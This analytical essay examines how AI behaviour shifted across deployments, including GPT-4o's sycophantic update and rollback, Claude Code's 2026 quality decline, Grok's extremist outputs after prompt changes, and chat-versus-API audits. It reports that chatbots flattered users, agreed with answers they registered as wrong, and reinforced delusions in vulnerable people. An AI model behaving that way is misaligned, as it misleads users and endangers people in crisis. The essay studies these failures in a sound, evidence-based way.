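Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more detailed account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate updates and tested the best few on users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

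OpenAI, by contrast, said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the employees remember the warning correctly, OpenAI's description makes it sound vaguer than it was.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. The metrics OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would score well on them. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on whether the user was pleased, such as independent judgments of whether the praise was deserved. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

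### Evidence about incentives

The Times reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. This is better evidence about incentives than outsiders usually get, because it describes how a business goal could have affected the model. OpenAI collected signs of user approval, rewarded them in training, and then chose to ship a candidate that did well on approval and return visits.

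Commercial pressure may not have been necessary for the sycophancy. A charity that ran a chatbot might also train on user ratings, since a thumbs-down often means that something is wrong. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The rollback did not vary the incentives, because the same company, with much the same goals, launched the update and withdrew it after public criticism. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that the episode was much more than a problem of training methods.

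OpenAI continued to focus on usage after the rollback. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Some experimental evidence suggests that users do not always reward more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made a series of economic decisions, many of them after a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, an added instruction made the model more sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants rated these conversations 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary ones. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

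These differences are tiny, and the researchers chose the participants' tasks. People who bring their own business plans or troubles to ChatGPT may respond differently to praise, as the users who preferred HH apparently did. The ordinary chatbots were also already sycophantic, so the result suggests that people didn't want more flattery, but it doesn't suggest that they disliked the amount they were already getting.

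### What persisted after the rollback

OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version that was already too sycophantic. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates caused the problem, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored in place of the April update, HH. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's math, science and coding. If the rollback worked as intended, it removed whatever sycophancy HH had added but left what was already there in March.

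The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It described the chatbot as an echo chamber for some people throughout the spring and summer. The April update, HH, was live for less than a week, so it can't account for crises that began months later. The cases also have no comparison group, so they don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

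Independent checks soon after the rollback were limited. A reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea metaphorically, then told her there was no evidence that any human is a deity. This was a single question, with no reply from the withdrawn version for comparison. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also questioned what tests for sycophancy would have shown even if the company had run them before launch.

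OpenAI published sycophancy measurements when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In an offline evaluation where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still quite sycophantic after the rollback. These figures don't show how much worse the withdrawn version was, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with the latest GPT-4o.

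The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. A model trained this way could learn to avoid only the flattery the scoring system recognizes. Adler had warned Goldman in the spring that a company might teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raised the same long-term concern but described subtler sycophancy as a large improvement in the short term. The A/B tests used real conversations, but they would also overlook any flattery the measurement missed.

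OpenAI later filled some of the gaps in its testing. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance, which the company introduced with an update to its default model in October 2025.

### Sycophancy across companies and releases

If sycophancy came mainly from one bad update, other models should have much less of it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The messages covered 30 decisions, with two messages for each from users leaning opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the considerations in each reply that supported or opposed the user's leaning.

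Because the messages are paired, a model that listed the same considerations to everyone would support one user and oppose the other, averaging equal support and opposition. Every model gave more support than opposition, as did the GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 chatbots from the experiment. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (p = 0.136). The estimated slope was slightly upward, but even if it continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the chatbots with the added instruction.

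The measure counts one-sided arguments and covers only the first reply, sent through the API with the same system prompt for every model. A chatbot that praised an idea extravagantly but listed its pros and cons evenly would look balanced, although the researchers also found no significant trend in flattery or agreement. In 24.4% of cases, the rater found no considerations on either side and the researchers recorded an even split, which would make models look more alike. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o was no longer available to test, but it was live for only a few days and would hardly affect a trend over years.

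Still, these results suggest that sycophancy extends beyond OpenAI and its April update. The reason could be shared incentives, since all eight companies want people to use their products, but the companies also use similar training methods and data. The lack of a clear trend since 2024 is evidence against the idea that competition is making models steadily more sycophantic, though the companies may have already reached the level their users like.

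Sycophantic advice doesn't necessarily push people further the way they already lean. In the same experiment, people with opposite leanings made more similar choices if they talked to the ordinary chatbot than if they had no chat, apparently because its replies still contained useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect.

### Two versions of Llama

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so researchers can compare old and new versions in the same setting at any time and examine the internals of both. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which share base weights but differ in post-training. When a user expressed a false belief about a trivia question, Llama 3.1 agreed 39% of the time and Llama 3.3 agreed 3.5% of the time.

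Pandey examined the models' attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, to see what had changed. Each model has 5,120 heads. Pandey ranked them by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions, and again by how differently they responded to true and false statements. The top 72 heads in each ranking had 57 in common in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3, when chance would produce about one. Pandey concludes that the same small group of heads registers an error whether the model is judging a statement or responding to a mistaken user, and that the newer training reduced agreement with mistaken users without removing this group.

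A second test removed from each model's internal activity the pattern that distinguishes wrong opinions from right ones. Agreement with users' errors rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3, so the newer model seems to rely more on this pattern to avoid agreeing with errors. But based on the original rates, Llama 3.3 would still have agreed only about 30% of the time after the removal, compared with about 50% for Llama 3.1, so some of the improvement survived.

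In a controlled version of the experiment, Pandey also trained two smaller models specifically against sycophancy, which reduced it from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other. A detector that learned to recognize sycophancy from a model's internal activity still worked about as well at recognizing false statements. Between Mistral and its retrained version, Zephyr, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, while the relationship between the two rankings of heads hardly changed.

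If these results hold for commercial models, a provider could make sycophancy rare without removing what produces it, and a new prompt or another round of training might bring it back. But the counts of 57 and 51 heads measure the overlap between two lists within each model, so they don't show that the same heads are on the lists in both versions. Pandey also used single questions rather than long conversations.

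The results may apply least to the behavior that made GPT-4o notorious. Praising a terrible business plan is probably closer to agreeing with an opinion than to agreeing with a factual error, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When Pandey tested agreement on matters of opinion, the models used many of the same heads but a different internal pattern, and disabling the heads had small and inconsistent effects.

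## When behavior changed and the weights did not

OpenAI had to restore the old weights to undo GPT-4o's flattery. Providers have also described cases in which a deployment setting changed and the weights stayed fixed. If the provider later restores the old setting, researchers get another reversal design. The most detailed account covers Claude Code in March and April 2026.

### Three changes to Claude Code

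On April 23, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. It said the API had not been affected.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model generally gives better answers when it thinks longer, and users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could return to high effort with a command, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the medium default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

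The caching fault began on March 26. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make this cheaper, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache. The cache would be gone once a session had been idle for more than an hour, so Anthropic set Claude Code to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back, and send a shorter conversation. Because of a bug, Claude Code dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning.

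The model's context still included its past actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself, forgot decisions and chose odd tools. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the bug also deleted the model's reasoning about the current step. Each deletion also made the conversation differ from its cached copy, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

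On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in the final response. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, which makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic later found that the limit lowered results on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed it on April 20. It did not explain how a length limit makes code worse. The model may partly work out its next step in the text between tool calls, much as GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in 2023 when it wrote out the steps.

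### Why the faults looked like one decline

The dates overlap only in part:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| March 4 to March 25 | Medium effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium effort and caching fault |
| April 7 to April 9 | Caching fault |
| April 10 to April 15 | None |
| April 16 to April 19 | Length limit |

Medium effort affected users who kept the default, while the caching fault affected users who returned to a session after an hour or more. Suppose medium effort lowered the success rate by 3 points in 80% of sessions and the caching fault lowered it by 20 points in 10% of them. The average success rate would fall by 4.4 points, but someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would see no change, and someone with both problems would see a drop of 23 points. If those two people discussed their experiences online, each might reasonably think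 the other was mistaken.

None of the three changes was in effect from April 10 to April 15, at least for users who had installed the fixed version. If complaints fell during those six days and rose again on April 16, that would support Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic has the feedback by date, but its account does not include the number of complaints per day. People also take time to notice an improvement, so six days may be too short for complaints to fall.

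The length limit is hard to study in Opus 4.7 because the limit and the model arrived on the same day, so users had not used Opus 4.7 in Claude Code before the limit. The limit also overlapped with one of the model upgrades in Hua's study of developers. Opus 4.6 had been in use for weeks, so its users provide a better before-and-after comparison.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium reasoning effort. The company decided that the trade was worth making, but it misjudged what its users wanted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right that Anthropic's internal evaluations and staff use failed to catch any of the three problems.

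The tests did not catch the caching fault, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had its own models review the same code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

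Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read its account, and he estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each one did (ablations) and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Anthropic did not name that evaluation or say how many tasks it had, and "3%" could mean 3 percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. On a test with 500 tasks, a 3-point difference between two runs could easily be chance, and a company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a drop on one of them even if nothing got worse. The result is more convincing because it appeared in two models.

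These ablations are the best evidence in the episode because they held the weights fixed and changed only the prompt. They covered two models, each with and without the limit, although Anthropic published only the score differences. On that one evaluation, the limit lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, so its effect depended little on the model.

### Laurenzo's audit

Three weeks before Anthropic's account, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD whose team builds compilers, published an audit of her team's logs. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she had Claude Opus 4.6 analyze 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking.

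The audit measured how much the model investigated before it changed anything:

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Research actions per change | 8.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

In the later period, one edit in three was to a file the model had not recently read. Whole-file rewrites rose from 4.9% of changes to 11.1%. Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik had written a script that stopped the model from quitting when it used phrases such as "good stopping point". The script never fired before March 8 and fired 173 times in the next 17 days. If Vanik chose the phrases after he noticed the new behavior, this count exaggerates the change.

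Laurenzo could not read most of the thinking, so she estimated its length from the signature that Claude Code's logs include with each block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, the signature's length closely tracked the text's length (r = 0.971). According to ai-suka (2026), she estimated a median of about 2,200 characters until February 8, 720 in late February and 600 after March 12. But McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the signature is the encrypted reasoning, while the visible text is only a summary of it. The correlation may therefore show only that the signature's length tracks the summary's length. Only Anthropic can decrypt the signatures and check.

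Laurenzo concluded that the model's work suffered because it was thinking less. She did not conclude that its weights were worse, and wrote that "the raw model is still capable" of its earlier performance. She also found that thinking varied more by time of day from March on and was shortest at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when American internet use is high, and inferred that Anthropic was rationing it. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the audit, a commenter who claimed to have written the audit accused Anthropic of cutting thinking to about a tenth for subscribers and hiding the text so that nobody would notice.

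### What Anthropic confirmed

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on April 6. He said that hiding the thinking affected only the display, but he confirmed two changes that could have shortened the thinking itself. Claude Code had adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, on February 9 with the launch of Opus 4.6. He dated the second change, the move to medium effort, to March 3.

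InfoQ acknowledged that Anthropic had not verified everything in the audit but found that the symptoms closely matched the three causes. The dates match less well. Reads per edit fell most in the period that began on February 13, and 19 of its 23 days were before the effort change. The last period ended on March 23, three days before the caching fault began, and the length limit came even later. So of the three causes, only medium effort could have contributed to the figures in the table, and it can't explain the February decline. Laurenzo also said her team had found no combination of effort settings that stopped the model from taking the easiest path.

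Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better. Posting as bcherny, Cherny told another user that five of the user's sessions had run at high effort, but that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts and had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off. Anthropic's later account does not list this among the causes. One Hacker News commenter reported that turning adaptive thinking off and raising the effort restored pre-March performance, though tokens ran out about 40% faster. The commenter claiming to have written the audit had already tried this without success.

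A change in weights could also have contributed to the February decline. The audit's baseline began on January 30, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. Unless Laurenzo's team had early access, its first sessions must have used an earlier model, so the audit may compare two models as well as two settings.

The team's work changed too. It sent about as many prompts in March as in February, but the number of API requests rose 80-fold, partly because it was running many more agents at once. Laurenzo estimated that the model's poor performance had multiplied requests by 8 to 16 beyond what the expansion explained, but that estimate depends on how many requests the expanded workload would otherwise have needed. Another commenter suggested that dozens of agents writing code simultaneously might have produced a codebase that no model could maintain. The audit can't rule this out because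 it has no comparison group, such as a team whose workload stayed the same.

The rationing claim remains unverified. According to Techzine, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, denied that Anthropic weakens its models to cope with peak demand. Anthropic was openly short of computing power, however. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The shortage gave Anthropic a reason to ration thinking, but the audit's time-of-day pattern comes from one team, whose tasks may also have varied by hour.

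### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the previous summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed complaints from August and early September to three bugs, this time further from the user, in the software and servers that run the company's models.

From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long conversations. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

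A small share of requests can reach a large share of users because people send many messages. If each message has a chance p of going astray, the chance that at least one of n messages does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of being affected. This assumes that each message is routed independently, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server. Sticky routing concentrates the errors on fewer users, who each get many more of them. Customers who reached the model through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. The share of messages affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

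On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the reply. The error affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug sometimes excluded the most likely next token from consideration. Anthropic had seen a version of this problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug in the compiler for the TPUs, which occurred only with certain models and certain batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic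 confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It did not say what share of requests either TPU bug affected.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

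Fixes took time to reach everyone. On September 12, Anthropic reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues. But it finished deploying the routing fix to its own platform only by September 16, and to Amazon's by September 18. A researcher who used September 12 as the end of the faults would have counted some faulty replies as normal.

The TPU faults plausibly left the weights alone, because Anthropic describes errors in how the servers turned the model's calculations into text. The routing error is less clear. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the long-conversation servers ran a model with different training, though Anthropic said only that the servers were configured differently. If Kellogg was right, users whose requests were misrouted got different weights under the same model name.

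### Grok's changed instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI blamed changed instructions for several episodes in 2025. In May, its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's statement, which IT-Online reproduced, attributed this to an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt on May 14 that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

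In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update that it made late on July 7 and that was active for 16 hours. It said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by afaqs (2025). The update had brought back old code containing instructions for the bot, and xAI then removed that code. Some of the instructions, listed by the television station KEYT, told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A bot that follows both instructions could well produce something extremist when it replies to an extremist post.

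Musk's comments complicate this explanation. On July 4, three days before the update, he announced that Grok was significantly improved, so something else may have changed that week. On July 12, Maginative reported, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. He may have meant the general difficulty of steering Grok between political extremes. The prompt and the foundation model could both have contributed, because an instruction to match an extremist's tone has more effect on a model that learned extremist material in training. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) includes an interview with Patrick Hall, an academic who also pointed to training data and instructions working together.

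xAI froze Grok's account on X on the evening of July 8, but people could still talk to the chatbot in a private tab. Someone could have given both versions the same posts during the 16 hours to test whether the behavior was limited to the public bot. If it was, that would have been good evidence for xAI's explanation, provided that both versions used the same weights.

The prompts xAI published were less helpful than the company had promised. Willison found that their history did not include the line about political correctness, so outsiders could not confirm that Grok had ever received it.

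The July episode also affected a later model. Soon after releasing Grok 4, xAI disclosed that when asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts (Willison, 2025). When asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompts to prevent both behaviors. Removing the faulty code in July had not fully restored the earlier conditions, because a chatbot that searches the web can find reports of its predecessor's behavior.

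### How much outsiders could check

Anthropic's account of the 2026 faults states that the "API and inference layer were unaffected", meaning the systems that run the model, but does not mention weights. InfoQ reported this as a statement that the weights were unaffected, and Willison concluded that the models were not the cause. That is a reasonable reading, since Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but it relies on the company's word.

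A company can also be mistaken about its own product. In April, according to vibecodehq, someone asked Cherny whether he knew of any internal changes that could have caused the decline, and he said there were none. The caching fault was probably in effect at the time. He may have been sincere, since Anthropic had not yet published a cause and the fault was hard to reproduce.

Outsiders could test the claim by using Opus 4.6 without Claude Code. If the harness was at fault, the model should have worked as well as ever in other companies' coding tools. One Hacker News commenter reported that it had become much worse in GitHub's Copilot too. Another cited an independent tracker that showed no decline even in Claude Code. Neither report is strong evidence, because the first is one person's impression and a tracker that starts a new session for each task would never trigger the caching fault.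 Some users pointed to falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tasks and differed little on the tasks the sets shared.

There is also little public evidence that Claude Code's behavior recovered after the fixes. Anthropic measured the effect of removing the length limit but published no such test for the other two fixes. Nolan quotes a user who found Claude Code barely usable in the days after the last fix. InfoQ describes another who reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. That user wrote a script to counteract several of the model's tendencies and got better results. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script did much more than lift a length limit.

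If Anthropic's explanation is right, people who accused it of secretly weakening the model had correctly noticed that Claude Code had got worse but were wrong about the cause. Nolan reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible for any problems, which left some feeling "gaslit". Users had enough evidence to detect a decline but not to identify its source, because a model that thinks less can make the same careless edits as one that has lost some ability.

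Unchanged weights can still be part of the cause, because how strongly a model reacts to a line in its prompt depends on its training. Correcting the behavior by changing a setting therefore doesn't rule out the model as part of the cause, and neither did the patch to GPT-4o's prompt. Measuring this sensitivity requires testing the same line on several models. Anthropic now plans to do this in Claude Code by running a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

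## The same model name in the chat product and the API

Providers often run the same model in a chat product and an API at the same time. Researchers can compare the two settings without waiting for the provider to change anything, and with two models they can test all four combinations of model and setting. The comparison matters because most published tests of AI models use the API, while most people use the chat product.

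### An audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how far GPT-4o and GPT-5 would encourage a user who was drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark created by team member Samuel Paech. Five came from users who seemed manic or psychotic, such as one who had slept two hours and thought the elevators were obeying them. Five raised conspiracy theories, for example about vaccine contracts or weather control. The other four covered topics such as AI consciousness and the brain's magnetic fields.

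Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who would follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but not introduce it. The researchers ran one 20-turn conversation for each opening message in each of four conditions, totaling 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. In the chat product, research assistants copied messages by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT, using temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't influence the next. For the API, the team used chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, the aliases OpenAI offered to developers who wanted ChatGPT's current models.

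Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply. They looked for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection to safer topics and referral to outside help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3 and could mark several instances in one reply. The score is the total strength per turn, averaged over the 14 conversations. These are the human graders' average scores for negative behavior:

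| Negative behavior per turn | Chat product | API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 12.70 |
| GPT-5 | 2.26 | 1.95 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 lowered the score by 5.14 in the chat product and by 10.75 through the API. Moving from the chat product to the API raised GPT-4o's score by 5.30 and lowered GPT-5's by 0.31. The interaction is the difference between the two drops, −10.75 − (−5.14) = −5.61.

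The interaction is therefore about as large as the model effect in the chat product. Someone who tested only the API would report that GPT-5 had cut negative behavior by 85%, while the cut in ChatGPT was about 70%. The ratio between the two models is also larger through the API, so the interaction appears whether effects are measured as differences or as ratios.

The interface mattered much more for some behaviors than for others:

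| Score per turn | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, chat | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Escalation | 1.73 | 3.01 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Help referral | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| All positive behaviors | 2.39 | 0.29 | 3.22 | 5.05 |

More than half of GPT-4o's gap in negative behavior between the chat product and the API came from delusion reinforcement, and very little came from sycophancy. The largest relative difference was in help referral, where GPT-4o scored 40 times higher in the chat product.

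Kirgis and colleagues stress that GPT-5 in the chat product still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. Their figure is a score of 0.78, in which a strong compliment can count as 2 or 3, so the number of sycophantic acts per turn was probably lower. But GPT-5 scored higher for sycophancy than for pushback (0.44), even with users who badly needed someone to disagree with them.

Averages over 20 turns also hide how behavior changed during a conversation. In the chat product, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had about the same average score for help referral, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. In the early turns, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than in the chat product, but after turn 15 it behaved much the same in both.

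### Sample size, graders and weights

With only 14 conversations per condition, these estimates are imprecise. If we treat the conditions as independent, the published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of 1.4 to 9.2 for GPT-4o's interface gap of 5.30 and −9.8 to −1.4 for the interaction of −5.61. Both effects are probably real, but they could be much smaller or larger than estimated.

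The evidence that GPT-5's gap runs in the opposite direction is much weaker. Its negative behavior was 0.31 points lower through the API, but the interval runs from 1.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher, so there may be no gap. GPT-5 also showed more positive behavior through the API (5.05 against 3.22), but the interval for that difference just includes zero.

The two human graders agreed only moderately. Their scores for individual replies had a correlation of 0.41 for the eight separate behaviors and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. Agreement was good on help referral (0.68), which is easy to recognize, and poor on sycophancy (0.21). Random disagreement has a limited effect here because each condition averages two graders' scores over 280 replies. Bias would be more serious, and the graders' notes show that they knew which model they were grading. One called the difference between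 the models "sort of insane". The GPT-5 grader worked from transcripts and found the same overall pattern, though some of the replies it graded were its own.

Only the opening messages were the same across conditions. After that, Kimi K2 responded to whatever the chatbot had written, so a slightly more cautious first reply could lead to a very different conversation by turn 10. Real conversations can diverge in the same way. Because the interface gap includes this divergence, it doesn't measure how differently the two services would answer the same message.

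The researchers also had to assume that both interfaces served the same weights. OpenAI stated in its documentation that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot used in ChatGPT, but outsiders couldn't check this. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning, quantization, system prompts, tools and safety filters could have differed. If the weights differed, some of the apparent interface effect comes from the model.

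### The endpoint that reversed

Kirgis and colleagues also found that gpt-5-chat-latest had changed dramatically within two months. For the 14 opening messages in their study, they compared the original Spiral-Bench results from mid-August 2025 with their own API conversations from early October. GPT-5 graded both sets, and no human graded the August replies. The endpoint showed roughly 10 times as much negative as positive behavior in August, but more positive than negative behavior in October. The ratio was about 2.6 to 1 in the human graders' October scores.

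GPT-4o's endpoint behaved about the same in both months, so it can serve as a comparison group. If the simulated user, the grader or the test software had changed, GPT-4o's scores would probably have moved too. The most likely explanation is therefore that OpenAI changed what it served as gpt-5-chat-latest. But the comparison covers only the API, so it doesn't show directly how ChatGPT changed.

OpenAI designed gpt-5-chat-latest as an alias that followed ChatGPT, although the researchers present the reversal as a case of behavior changing while the model and version stayed the same. On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognize distress better and guide people toward real-world support. In the company's own tests, where higher scores are better, the mental health score rose from 0.273 for the August 15 version to 0.926 for the October 3 version, and the emotional reliance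 score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. Scores in several unrelated categories, such as extremism, hardly changed. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

This update fits the reversal well, because it targeted the kind of conversation that Spiral-Bench simulates. The link is still an inference, because it assumes the alias had moved before the October conversations. If it is correct, the reversal came from an update that OpenAI announced, and the lesson is about aliases more than secret changes. The table of models and interfaces describes only the versions OpenAI served that October. An audit in August would have produced a different figure for GPT-5 through the API, and perhaps a different interaction.

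### Other comparisons of chat and API

A larger audit found that chat products were usually more sycophantic than the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. They turned off memory, disabled tools where they could, and submitted each question to both interfaces within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to occur between the two submissions. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

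Their sycophancy test used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post had a second version in which the person in the wrong tells the story. A model that sides with the poster both times is agreeing with whoever is asking. Models did this in 20.9% of pairs through the API and 32.8% in the chat products. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 27.4% through the API and 55.8% in the chat product. GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly less sycophantic in the chat product.

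The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests, to see whether the prompts explained the gap. These are the shares of pairs in which each model sided with both posters:

| Model | API | API with system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
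| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |

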